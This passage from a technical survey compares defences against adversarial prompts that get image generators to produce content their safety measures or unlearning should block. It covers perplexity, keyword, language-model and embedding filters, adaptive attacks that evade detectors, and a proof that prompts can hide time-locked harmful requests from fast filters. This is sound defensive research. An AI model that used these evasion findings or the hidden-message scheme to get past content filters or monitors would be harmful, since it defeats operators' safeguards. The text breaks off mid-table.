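Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few strange ones raise it less in a long prompt. For example, if ordinary tokens have a probability of 1 in 100 and strange ones 1 in 100,000, adding three strange tokens to a ten-token prompt raises its perplexity from 100 to about 490. Adding five to a 45-token prompt raises it only to about 200. An operator could score short stretches of the prompt separately to avoid this, but each additional score would increase the chance of rejecting a benign prompt.

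Liu and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to measure the perplexity of prompts from four attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts averaged 2,776 and Prompting4Debugging's averaged 4,599. Ring-A-Bell, which assembles prompts whose embeddings resemble those of unsafe text, averaged 11,646. Liu and colleagues designed their own attack to produce readable prompts, which averaged 167. They conclude that a perplexity filter would easily catch the older attacks.

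For UnlearnDiffAtk, the average doesn't justify that conclusion. The variance that Liu and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11,700, more than four times the average. Since perplexity cannot be negative, a spread this wide means that a small number of prompts have very high values. If 4% of the prompts had a perplexity of 60,000 and the rest had 390, the average and the spread would be almost exactly those reported. They would also be close if 1.5% had 97,000 and the rest had about 1,340. A filter that rejects prompts with a perplexity above 1,000 would catch 4% of the attack prompts in the first hypothetical case and all of them in the second.

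*ActErase* (2026) and *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which present unlearning methods, instead describe UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts as perturbed but human-readable. The two descriptions are nearly identically worded and come without measurements, so they hardly count as independent evidence. They may still be partly right, since most of a long prompt remains readable after an attack adds five tokens. Liu and colleagues had a reason to stress that rival attacks' prompts are unreadable, but their numbers show that at least some UnlearnDiffAtk prompts are very improbable as text.

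Whether a prompt fails the check depends on the threshold, which the operator has to set using legitimate prompts. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) describes a test of this for chat models, with thresholds set using 735 real user prompts. A threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of them (about 7) caught 68% of one group of attack prompts, while one that wrongly rejected 5% (about 37) caught 94%.

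An image service could not reuse that threshold, because different language models give different perplexities for the same text, and people write differently to image generators than to chat assistants.

### Why ordinary image prompts resemble gibberish

In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested how natural several sets of prompts look. They measured the prompts' perplexity and ran a gibberish detector, a ready-made text classifier that separates meaningful text from nonsense.

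| Prompts | Flagged as gibberish | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, unmodified | 51% | 505 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 100% | 4,736 |
| Readable attack, first version | 33% | 653 |
| Readable attack, second version | 26% | 569 |

The detector caught every Ring-A-Bell prompt, but it also flagged about half of the prompts that real users wrote, so its detection rate alone overstates how well it works.

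Image prompts are often lists of comma-separated fragments. A user may type a subject, a medium, a type of light, a lens and a few words about quality, as in the invented example "lighthouse, gouache, fog, 35 mm, muted colours". Each item is a sensible instruction to an image generator, but the items do not form a sentence, and each is little help in predicting the next. A language model will tend to give such a list a high perplexity, and a detector trained on ordinary prose can easily mistake it for nonsense.

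The 51% is not quite a false positive rate, because Komaei Koma and colleagues used the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity scores, and an operator might want to reject many of those for their content. But the gibberish detector is meant to judge the form of the text, and the people who wrote these prompts had not run a search for strange tokens. If benign users write in the same style, the detector will reject about half of their prompts too. A public image service could not use such a filter, even if attacks were common. A better estimate would need a large sample of benign image prompts.

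Some attack prompts are also fluent, and *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending image generators, describes them as difficult to flag at the text level. Measurements by Komaei Koma and colleagues support this, since their gibberish detector flagged a smaller share of readable attack prompts than of unmodified user prompts from I2P. Lowering the detector's threshold would not help unless it then flagged a larger share of the attacks than of the user prompts.

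The order is reversed for perplexity, where the readable attacks average slightly higher (569 and 653) than the user prompts (505). These averages are so close that a threshold between them would probably reject many user prompts. The two measures may give different orders because a language model wrote the readable attacks. Its sentences may be better formed than the fragments users write, but less familiar in content.

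Perplexities from different studies are not comparable. For Ring-A-Bell, Komaei Koma and colleagues report an average of 4,736, while Liu and colleagues report 11,646. The two groups did not test the same set of prompts and may have used different language models. UnlearnDiffAtk's average of 2,776 therefore cannot simply be added to the table above between 653 and 4,736.

Komaei Koma and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk in their attack experiments but not in their detectability test. Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of its prompts but had no benign prompts for comparison. Neither study shows what share of UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts a perplexity filter or gibberish detector would catch at a given false positive rate.

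### Filters that judge the meaning

A language-model filter uses a language model to judge whether the user is asking for forbidden content. It can recognise a description that avoids every banned word, and the operator can also instruct it to look for meaningless strings. Llama Guard, for example, is a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained to sort prompts and replies by type of risk.

Such filters do well in some tests on chat models. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that the best input filters detected about 70% to 100% of adversarial prompts in most settings. Attacks designed to hide their meaning evaded detection more often, but some filters caught those as well.

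These results may not carry over to image generators. A prompt that attacks a chat model has to convey a request to a language model, so another language model has a fair chance of detecting that request. A prompt that attacks an image generator only has to produce an embedding that steers the denoiser, and its added tokens may do that without meaning anything to the filter's language model. The filter can still reject the tokens as nonsense, but it may then also reject benign prompts written as lists of fragments. A capable language model trained on many image prompts may handle this better than a small gibberish detector, but researchers would have to test it on benign image prompts to find out.

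A prompt can also be harmless as text and still produce a harmful picture, as many I2P prompts do, because the generator has learned associations that the words do not express. A filter that reads only the words cannot find those associations, however well it understands the language. Its developers would have to learn from the generator's output which harmless-looking phrases produce harmful pictures.

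An embedding-similarity filter replaces the judgement with a calculation. An encoder f turns the prompt p and a description c of a forbidden concept into vectors, and the filter computes the similarity of the two:

S(p, c) = ⟨f(p), f(c)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors if both have length 1. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The filter rejects the prompt if S exceeds a threshold τ. Paraphrases of a forbidden request tend to have similar vectors, so this filter can catch some that a keyword filter would miss.

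*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) points out that a small change in wording can bring S just below the threshold τ, so the prompt passes the filter but keeps its harmful intent. If τ is 0.80, a prompt that scores 0.81 needs only a slight change to pass. The operator can lower τ, but the filter will then also reject harmless prompts on related subjects, such as medical drawings or classical sculpture when the forbidden concept is nudity.

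### How the filters did against known attacks

*AdvI2I* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared all four kinds of filter on prompts from existing attacks. The keyword filter used a fixed list. The language-model filter looked for explicit terms and nonsensical strings, and the embedding filter looked for prompts close to unsafe concepts but far from safe ones.

The tests covered four attacks and one variant. QF-Attack and SneakyPrompt insert short token sequences into a prompt. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion start with longer random sequences and modify them. The variant is MMA-Diffusion with explicit words removed from the finished prompts. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination.

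| Attack | No filter | Perplexity | Keyword | Language model | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack | 68% | 16% | 28% | 20% | 22% |
| SneakyPrompt | 48% | 28% | 46% | 14% | 30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| MMA-Diffusion, explicit words removed | 64% | 34% | 64% | 2% | 34% |

All four filters stopped most Ring-A-Bell prompts, which read strangely and are full of explicit words. SneakyPrompt was harder to stop. Without a filter, it succeeded on 48 of every 100 prompts. The keyword filter lowered that rate by only two percentage points, and more than half of the successful prompts passed the perplexity filter. The language-model filter stopped the most, but it still let through 14 of the 48.

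The two rows for MMA-Diffusion compare the attack with and without explicit words. Without them, its success rate when no filter was used fell from 100% to 64%, but the keyword filter went from stopping every prompt to stopping none. The perplexity and embedding filters also became much weaker, while the language-model filter still reduced the success rate to 2%. This is the best evidence in the comparison for using a language model instead of a keyword list.

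Averaged over the five rows, the success rate fell from about 76% without a filter to 28% with the keyword filter, 22% with the embedding filter, 18% with the perplexity filter and 9% with the language-model filter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that even simple filters work well against adversarial text. They had some stake in this result, because their own attack uses altered images instead of altered prompts.

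A more serious limitation is that the comparison measures only how many attacks get through, so a filter that rejected every prompt would score 0% in every row. Without each filter's false positive rate, an operator can't tell whether the perplexity filter blocked too many legitimate prompts to reach 6% on Ring-A-Bell. Such a score can be misleading, as with the gibberish detector that caught every Ring-A-Bell prompt but also flagged half of the I2P prompts.

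This comparison also omits UnlearnDiffAtk. Its prompts look more like those of QF-Attack and SneakyPrompt than those of Ring-A-Bell, because they combine a short token sequence with an otherwise ordinary prompt. The perplexity filter let through 24% of QF-Attack's successful prompts and 58% of SneakyPrompt's, compared with 6% of Ring-A-Bell's. If the form of a prompt determines whether the filter catches it, perplexity filters would be less effective against UnlearnDiffAtk than the Ring-A-Bell results suggest. But this is a guess that someone should test, because the attacks have different objectives.

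The only adaptive attack in the table is the variant without explicit words, which amounts to a simple adaptation to the keyword filter. The language-model filter's low rates were therefore measured only on existing prompts.

### A proof that some prompts defeat every fast filter

The experiments do not show whether a better filter could catch every adversarial prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter cannot be guaranteed to do so for every language model. The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles, a type of cryptographic puzzle, exist.

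A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in 1996 that requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as is known, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so using more computers at once does not help.

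In informal terms, the theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts, provided that it can produce a great many different ones. There is then an attacker, who needs about as much time per prompt as that source, and a language model M′ with two properties:

- The attacker's prompts can make M′ produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

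In the proof, an attacker hides a message in the random choices that go into writing an innocent prompt. Suppose a prompt has 200 places where either of two words would work equally well. The choices can then carry 200 binary digits, and the prompt reads naturally whichever words are chosen. The attacker writes a harmful request, locks it in a time-lock puzzle that looks like random digits, and uses those digits to choose the words. M′ recovers the digits from the prompt, runs long enough to solve the puzzle, and carries out the request.

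A fast filter can't do the same. Truly random digits produce an ordinary innocent prompt, and the attacker's digits look just as random unless the puzzle is solved. A fast filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could therefore also quickly tell locked messages from random digits, which is assumed to be impossible.

The theorem requires the filter to be faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that this is realistic because if the filter were as powerful as the model, an operator could use the filter in place of the model, and would also have to make the filter itself trustworthy. They also prove versions that hold against much slower filters, but in those the model holds a key that lets the attacker send it hidden messages.

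This sense of "indistinguishable" is stricter than the earlier ones because it covers every property of the text that a fast program could compute, including perplexity, banned words and similarity to a concept. If noise-prediction attacks had this property, no fast prompt filter could reliably tell them from legitimate prompts.

The theorem shows only that a model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues construct one that recovers hidden digits from its prompts and solves puzzles, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. Nothing suggests that Stable Diffusion decodes its prompts this way. The theorem also concerns language models, and Ball and colleagues do not apply it to image generators.

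The attacker in the proof also writes prompts exactly as the innocent source would. A noise-prediction attack has no such constraint, because its objective assigns every prompt the same prior probability. Its prompts can therefore differ measurably from ordinary ones, and Liu and colleagues found some with extreme perplexities. The theorem does not establish how many differ enough for a filter to be useful, so that has to be measured in experiments.

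The condition on speed is also less natural for image generators. A filter as powerful as the chat model it protects could replace that model, but a language model that reads image prompts cannot replace the image generator. An operator might reasonably run a filter that takes as long as generating the image, and the main theorem does not apply to a filter that slow.

Ball and colleagues argue that contrived examples are relevant because weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used a flaw of this kind in the software behind an Ethereum investment fund to take more than 60 million dollars. The comparison is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will catch everything, but it isn't evidence that a particular filter will miss a particular attack.

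They also prove a similar result for filters that check a model's output, but only where the harm is difficult to judge. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Nudity in a finished picture is closer to the easy case than their example is, a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, because a filter that can only send the model prompts and observe its answers is not enough. The operator of a hosted image generator has that access, so it can examine the prompt embedding as well as the words.

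## Can the prompt's embedding reveal what its words conceal?

The denoiser receives only the embedding that the text encoder makes from a prompt, not the words themselves. If a jumble of fragments causes an ordinary model to draw nudity, something in the jumble's embedding must be responsible. The jumble and an explicit request may have similar embeddings even if they share no words, so a detector that examines the embedding could catch both.

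The prompt's embedding shows how the generator interprets the words, although it holds no information beyond them, because the encoder computes it from them. A separate language model can only estimate that interpretation. Checking the embedding also takes little extra computation, since the generator has to run its encoder anyway.

But measuring distances between CLIP's own embeddings is not enough to identify unsafe prompts. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) plotted the embeddings of safe and unsafe prompts and found them mixed together. CLIP's training objective does not reward separating permitted requests from forbidden ones. The detectors below therefore add a trained component that takes the embedding as input.

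### Looking for listed concepts

Latent Guard, which appeared at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision, works like a keyword filter that compares meanings instead of spellings. The operator keeps a list of forbidden concepts, and the detector checks whether the prompt's embedding contains any of them.

To train the detector, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues started from 578 harmful concepts, such as "murder". A language model wrote 32,528 prompts that each contained one of the concepts, and then a safe version of each prompt, with the concept removed and the rest unchanged. The safe version of "a man gets murdered" could be "a man gets kissed". These pairs teach the detector to respond to the harmful concept rather than to the rest of the prompt.

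The trained component is a small layer on top of CLIP's encoder, whose weights stay fixed. It takes the embeddings of a prompt p and a concept c, gives more weight to the prompt tokens that relate to c, and produces one vector for the concept, h_c, and one for the prompt, h_p,c. Training moves h_c towards the vectors of prompts that contain c and away from those of the safe twins and of prompts about other concepts.

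The detector then rejects a prompt if, for at least one concept c on the list,

D(h_c, h_p,c) < γ

Here D is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and γ is a threshold. Because the layer accepts any concept as input, the operator can add or remove entries without retraining it.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts that were not in the training data. Some unsafe test prompts named the concept, some used a synonym, and some replaced the concept's name with text from an attack guided by the text encoder. Half of the prompts in each test were safe, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

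| Filter | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The keyword list did best when the prompt named the concept, but otherwise did no better than guessing. Plain CLIP similarity was almost as bad on adversarial prompts, so most of Latent Guard's advantage came from its trained layer. The language model did better than Latent Guard on adversarial prompts, but it has seven billion parameters and took 0.38 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard took about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts.

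Accuracy combines wrongly rejected safe prompts with missed unsafe ones, but we can still use the table to set limits on both. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the 86.7% accuracy in the test with named concepts means that the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to 26.6%. All three tests used the same safe prompts and threshold, so the false positive rate is the same in each and cannot exceed 26.6%. On adversarial prompts the two rates add up to 36.2%, so Latent Guard missed at least 9.6% of them. If the errors in the test with named concepts were evenly split, the false positive rate would be about 13%, far too high for a public service. But ordinary requests may be easier to recognise as safe than these safe counterparts of unsafe prompts.

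The detector performed worse on prompts from other sources. When Liu, Khakzar and colleagues tested it on a mixture of I2P prompts and safe captions, accuracy was 70.1% and AUROC was 0.749, even though they retuned the threshold for each outside dataset. An operator could not do this for attacks that haven't happened yet. The detector also depends on a thorough list of concepts. With only a tenth of the concepts on the list, accuracy on the I2P mixture fell to 56.1%.

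### Translating the embedding back into words

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) detects adversarial prompts without needing every concept listed in advance. It uses a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into a sentence, which should be close to what the user typed if the prompt is ordinary and should describe what the generator would draw if it is adversarial.

They trained the language model on ten million captions, a random sample from LAION-COCO, a public collection of image descriptions. The text encoder turned each caption into an embedding e, and the language model learned to recover the caption's tokens y₁, …, y_n by minimising

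−Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}; e)

The sum is small when the model assigns a high probability to each correct token, given the embedding and the tokens before it. The training data contained no adversarial prompts and needed no safety labels. Yang and colleagues left explicit captions in the sample because a model that had never learned explicit language could not translate a hidden explicit request.

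GuardT2I then rejects the prompt if the translation contains any of 25 forbidden terms, a list the operator can change at any time. If the translation contains none of them, a separate model compares its meaning with that of the original prompt, and GuardT2I rejects the prompt if the similarity is below a threshold. This comparison can catch a disguised request that the word list doesn't cover. The translation also gives the operator a readable reason for each rejection.

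All of this takes about 0.06 seconds, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 17.8 seconds to make an image on the same hardware. The checks can run while generation is starting and stop it early, so legitimate users don't have to wait longer.

Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on prompts from I2P and four automated attacks, and compared it with OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text. The last two columns give the false positive rate when 95% of the harmful prompts are detected.

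| Prompts | GuardT2I, AUROC | GuardT2I, false positives | OpenAI Moderation, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.999 | 0.35% | 0.70% |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.979 | 6.50% | 4.40% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.989 | 6.59% | 40.20% |
| I2P, sexual content | 0.931 | 25.50% | 35.50% |
| I2P, all categories | 0.926 | 34.96% | 59.09% |
| Prompting4Debugging | 0.984 | 41.67% | 25.42% |

The last row matters most here, because Prompting4Debugging is the only attack in the table that works with noise predictions. GuardT2I has a high AUROC on this attack, but to catch 95% of its prompts, it would have to reject 42% of benign ones. OpenAI's text classifier rejected fewer benign prompts at the same detection rate.

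At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, 8.75% of the Prompting4Debugging prompts still succeeded. GuardT2I seems to find a small group of these prompts very hard to tell from benign ones, and an attacker would keep those. The two figures for the attack are also slightly inconsistent, because AUROC cannot exceed about 0.979 if 5% of the attack prompts each score below 41.67% of the benign ones. Tied scores in a small test set could explain the difference, but both figures are best treated as approximate.

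GuardT2I's known false alarms occur when the language model fails to reproduce a rare term, so its translation differs from the prompt even though the user is hiding nothing. Prompts written as lists of fragments might cause the same problem, since the model learned from captions. If so, GuardT2I would share this weakness with filters that look for gibberish.

### One vector for the whole prompt

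Stable Diffusion's prompt embedding consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether one of these vectors could be enough to recognise an unsafe prompt. They chose the vector of the end marker, a token the encoder adds after the user's last word. In every prompt they measured, ordinary or adversarial, this token drew on the other tokens more than any other token did, so its vector acts as a summary of the prompt.

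Qi and colleagues compared these summaries across types of prompt using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution. The discrepancy from benign prompts was 0.993 for prompts with strange inserted tokens and 0.496 for prompts that replace explicit words with milder ones. The embedding therefore shows strange tokens more clearly than euphemisms.

Their detector, SafeGuider, which appeared at the 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, uses a three-layer neural network to classify the summary vector. The dataset contained 9,275 benign captions from Conceptual Captions, 8,585 unsafe prompts with substituted words, and 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion. They used about 80% of it to train the network and the rest to test it. The network outputs a safety score between 0 and 1, and SafeGuider treats a prompt as unsafe if the score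 is 0.5 or lower.

SafeGuider shortens unsafe prompts instead of refusing them. It tries removing different tokens and looks for a remaining set that has a safety score of at least 0.8 and an embedding still reasonably close to the original. It then generates an image from the shortened prompt. A user who carelessly included one unsafe detail would still get most of the requested picture.

Qi and colleagues compared SafeGuider's detection step with other filters on prompts from Prompting4Debugging and on two collections of harmless captions. The second collection, COCO, was not in SafeGuider's training data.

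| Filter | Prompting4Debugging prompts accepted | Conceptual Captions rejected | COCO captions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.18% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 35.32% | 2.00% | 0.15% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 14.68% | 29.40% | 35.13% |
| GuardT2I | 11.01% | 72.83% | 47.66% |
| SafeGuider | 0.46% | 0.70% | 0.15% |

SafeGuider is the only filter in the table that does well in every column. Its miss rate of 0.46% would correspond to one missed prompt out of 218. It accepted a higher share (5.48%) of the sexual prompts from I2P, which contain no optimised tokens.

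GuardT2I did much worse in this test than in its own paper. The threshold that Yang and colleagues set for a 5% false positive rate may not suit captions from another source, or the two groups may have configured the detector differently. Qi and colleagues were also comparing it with their own method. But GuardT2I and Latent Guard also scored poorly in a later comparison of detectors, so the problem is probably not limited to this test.

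SafeGuider's own false positive rates may be unreliable for a different reason, as all the benign prompts in its training data and tests were captions. Captions describe photographs plainly, while many people write image prompts in fragments. One of the adversarial examples that Qi and colleagues print is a comma-separated list with the name of an artist and an art website. The network could have partly learned to tell captions from user-written prompts, and testing it on more captions would not reveal this. Some of the benign captions contain words such as "nude" in a harmless sense, so the network has to do more than recognise forbidden words, but it could still be relying on the difference in style.

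Steering the prompt is also less safe than refusing it. The detection step missed only 0.46% of prompts from Prompting4Debugging, but the complete system removed only 82.57% of the nudity that an image classifier found in the original model's pictures. Some shortened prompts evidently still produced nudity despite their high safety scores. Searching for a shortened prompt also adds roughly 12 seconds to the 65 seconds needed to generate an image. An operator who cares most about safety could use the detection step alone and reject the prompts it flags.

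The approach also works with another text encoder, T5, which the newer generator Flux.1 uses alongside CLIP. After Qi and colleagues trained a new classifier for T5's embeddings, 6.44% of I2P's sexual prompts and 0.41% of Ring-A-Bell's still succeeded.

### Comparing a prompt with its neighbours

Latent Guard uses a fixed threshold for the distance between a prompt and a concept, and GuardT2I uses one for the similarity between two texts. *Disciplined Diffusion* criticizes the simplest filters of this kind because a slight rewording can get a prompt past a single threshold.

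The proposed alternative compares each prompt with groups of harmful and benign examples. A small network, trained on labelled prompts, first adjusts CLIP's embeddings so that prompts with the same label are close together. The system stores many adjusted embeddings with their categories. For a new prompt, it finds the nearest stored examples in each group and computes how close the prompt is to the harmful ones (d_mal) and to the benign ones (d_ben). A second network turns these two values into a safety score.

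As an invented example, suppose that a simple filter rejects prompts whose similarity to harmful content is above 0.80. A disguised request and a request for a medical drawing would both pass if each scored 0.79. If the disguised request has a similarity of only 0.40 to its nearest benign neighbours and the medical request has 0.85, a filter that also checks this second value could reject the disguised request and accept the medical one.

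This makes evasion harder, but the system still compares the final score with a threshold. Because d_ben depends only on the nearest benign examples, an adversarial prompt might only need to resemble a few of them, not the entire distribution of benign prompts that *Disciplined Diffusion* argues is hard to imitate.

When the score is too low, the system generates a picture but withholds it at first. It adds noise to one patch of the compressed picture at a time and measures how far this lowers the picture's similarity to the harmful examples. The patches with the largest effect probably contain the forbidden content, so the system blurs them and returns the rest. This is meant to deny attackers the clear yes or no they would get from a refusal. However, an attacker can still infer from a blurred area that the system detected something, and generating the picture takes computation that rejecting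 the prompt beforehand would avoid.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method removed 96.7% of the exposed body parts detected in images from I2P's sexual prompts. On two sets of SneakyPrompt prompts and one large set of explicit captions, it removed 98.4% to 99.7%. SafeGen, a method that changes the denoiser's attention layers, removed 92.7% on I2P and 98.0% to 99.4% on the others. These rates measure detection and blurring together. They don't show how often the embedding check would flag a benign prompt, because a system that blurred parts of every picture could also reach a high rate.

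### Attackers who know about the detector

Yang and colleagues argue that GuardT2I puts an attacker in a dilemma. The prompt needs an embedding with an explicit meaning to produce explicit pictures, but it also has to resemble the translation of that embedding to pass the similarity check. A prompt that met both requirements would itself look explicit, and the list of forbidden words might catch the translation.

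The GuardT2I paper tested its detector on 100 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, with an attacker who knew everything about both the generator and the detector. The attacker searched for prompts that would produce unsafe images and also agree with GuardT2I's translations of their embeddings. Putting more weight on evading GuardT2I raised the share of prompts that passed from 33% to 71%, but lowered the share of passing prompts that produced unsafe images from 36% to 13%. The highest overall success rate was 16%, when 62% of prompts passed and about 26% of those produced unsafe images.

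This supports the dilemma, but the rate rose from 16% to 24% when the search was twice as long. An attacker who succeeds in about a quarter of attempts can discard the rest. Yang and colleagues also report that successful prompts tended to produce poorer images, which might matter only to some attackers.

Qi and colleagues measured a much lower attack success rate for SafeGuider. Their adaptive attack, which started from Prompting4Debugging prompts, succeeded at most 1.84% of the time. Adding extra end markers to the prompts made no difference.

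The attack's search seems to have been weak. When its only goal was to pass SafeGuider, just 7.34% of its prompts did so. SafeGuider accepts more than 99% of ordinary captions, so an attacker who gave up on the forbidden picture could pass by submitting one of those. The 1.84% is therefore a result about this one attack, and it is little evidence of how well SafeGuider would resist a determined attacker with a better search, who might both pass it and produce the forbidden picture.

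Both adaptive attacks were also based on MMA-Diffusion, which steers the prompt's embedding towards that of an explicit request, and therefore towards what the detector is designed to detect. If the generator draws nudity only when the embedding has an explicit meaning, an attacker has to choose between evading the detector and getting nudity. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary model but less so for an unlearned one.

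### Do these detectors work for unlearned models?

Methods such as ESD and UCE leave the text encoder unchanged, so they alter how the denoiser responds to an embedding, not the embedding itself. To succeed, an adversarial prompt needs an embedding that makes the altered denoiser still generate the erased concept. That embedding doesn't have to be close to the concept, and Beerens and colleagues found that effective embeddings moved away from the concept's description.

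In the worst case, a detector would block only prompts that unlearning has already made ineffective. Suppose the detector rejects every embedding within a certain distance of "nudity", and unlearning has made the denoiser ignore exactly those embeddings. Every prompt that can still produce nudity would then pass the detector.

This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result, but it fits how researchers classify attacks. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues state that Latent Guard is meant for attacks guided by the text encoder, and they list Prompting4Debugging separately because it compares noise predictions. Komaei Koma and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks that use the unlearned model itself from attacks that search the encoder's embedding space. *AEIOU* (2024), which presents another defence against unsafe prompts, warns that a defence that resists one family of attacks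 may not resist another.

The best available evidence comes from Prompting4Debugging, and it at first seems to contradict the inference. SafeGuider caught all but 0.46% of its prompts, and GuardT2I caught most of them, though with a high false-positive rate. The prompts also worked against the unlearned model ESD, which produced nudity for about 78% of them in tests by Qi and colleagues and 79% in tests by Yang and colleagues. Some prompts can therefore break an unlearned model and still have embeddings that a detector recognises.

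But Qi and colleagues also ran the prompts on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the success rate was 87.22%. Most of them therefore act as requests for nudity in the original model too, so their embeddings still carry that meaning for an unchanged denoiser. The inference, however, is about prompts that work on the unlearned model but not on the original. A test set with few such prompts can't show that embedding detectors catch them, even if it shows that the detectors catch other attacks on unlearned models.

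GuardT2I's false positive rates are weak evidence in the other direction. Ring-A-Bell and Prompting4Debugging both target unlearned models, but Ring-A-Bell searches using the text encoder rather than noise predictions. When set to catch 95% of adversarial prompts, GuardT2I wrongly rejected 0.35% of benign prompts for Ring-A-Bell and 41.67% for Prompting4Debugging. We would expect this gap if attacks based on noise predictions leave less of the concept in the embedding. However, OpenAI's classifier, which uses only the words, also did much worse on Prompting4Debugging than on Ring-A-Bell, so the gap may come from how explicit or strange the prompts are as text.

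Some detectors could also catch a prompt whose embedding is far from the forbidden concept. GuardT2I rejects prompts that differ from their translations, whatever the translation is about. SafeGuider was trained on prompts full of strange tokens, so it may detect the tokens themselves as well as the request. Latent Guard checks only for the concepts on its list, so it has no other way to catch such a prompt.

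UnlearnDiffAtk would be a more direct test than Prompting4Debugging, because it does not need the original model's noise predictions. The published tests of GuardT2I and SafeGuider do not include it. The adversarial prompts in Latent Guard's main tests came from an attack guided by the encoder, and those in *Disciplined Diffusion*'s nudity tests came from SneakyPrompt.

The result for UnlearnDiffAtk is hard to predict. The attack adds a few tokens to the original prompt, so if that prompt comes from I2P, a detector may recognise the unsafe request in the original text. But I2P prompts are among the harder ones for these detectors. To find out what the added tokens contribute, researchers would have to run a detector on each prompt with and without them, and report separately on the prompts that fail to produce nudity in the original model.

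All four detectors target unsafe content, which leaves a further gap for styles and objects. An operator could add "Van Gogh" or "church" to Latent Guard's list without retraining, but its training concepts were all harmful, and Liu, Khakzar and colleagues did not test it on painters or buildings. Even if it recognised such concepts, it would reject ordinary requests that mention a church, as a keyword filter does.

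Some unlearning methods, such as AdvUnlearn, change the text encoder, so a detector trained on the original encoder's embeddings may misclassify the new ones. Qi and colleagues point out that SafeGuider can run a separate copy of CLIP, which would keep the classifier's input similar to its training data. But the detector would then examine a different embedding from the one the denoiser receives, and the main reason for examining embeddings was to check the denoiser's actual input. Retraining the detector on the new encoder's embeddings would avoid this, but the operator would have to retrain it after every encoder update.

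## Can the attack be seen while the image is being made, or in the finished image?

An adversarial prompt can consist of odd fragments or fluent sentences, and its embedding may be far from the forbidden concept, but it succeeds only if the denoiser generates the forbidden image. Noise-prediction attacks select prompts by their effect on the denoiser. A detector could therefore ignore the prompt and examine the denoiser's predictions or the finished image.

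A classifier of the finished image can't run until generation ends, and an earlier check can work only if the content takes shape early. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) gave an example of content taking shape early in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*. They gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody scene in the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass in every later step, and the finished image still contained blood.

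The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the finished picture. Solving the training formula for the clean picture gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t | c)) / √a_t

At every step the program has the noisy picture x_t and the predicted noise, so it can compute x̂₀, the denoiser's current estimate of the final image. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small network that takes this estimate in compressed form and predicts the scores image classifiers would give the decoded picture. The network makes decoding unnecessary, but it also learns the classifiers' mistakes.

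### In-Generation Detection

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler method, In-Generation Detection (IGD). At step 5 of the 50 generation steps, the program copies the denoiser's predicted noise, arranges it as a single list of numbers, and passes it to a five-layer neural network. If the network classifies the list as unsafe, generation stops. Otherwise it continues unchanged.

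They trained the network on 1,400 prompts from I2P, 200 from each of its seven categories, and 1,400 COCO captions. The training data contained no adversarial prompts. They expected the network to detect such prompts anyway because, in a two-dimensional plot, the predicted noise for sexual prompts from I2P overlapped with the predicted noise for Ring-A-Bell's versions of them, although the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt formed separate groups.

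The test on plain prompts used 647 I2P prompts and the same number of COCO captions. For the adversarial test, Yang, Huang and colleagues applied five attacks, including Prompting4Debugging, to 200 sexual prompts from I2P. They again used equal numbers of captions. The table compares IGD with three of their seven baselines, and its last two columns average the results of the plain and adversarial tests.

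| Detector | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, adversarial | Average accuracy | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
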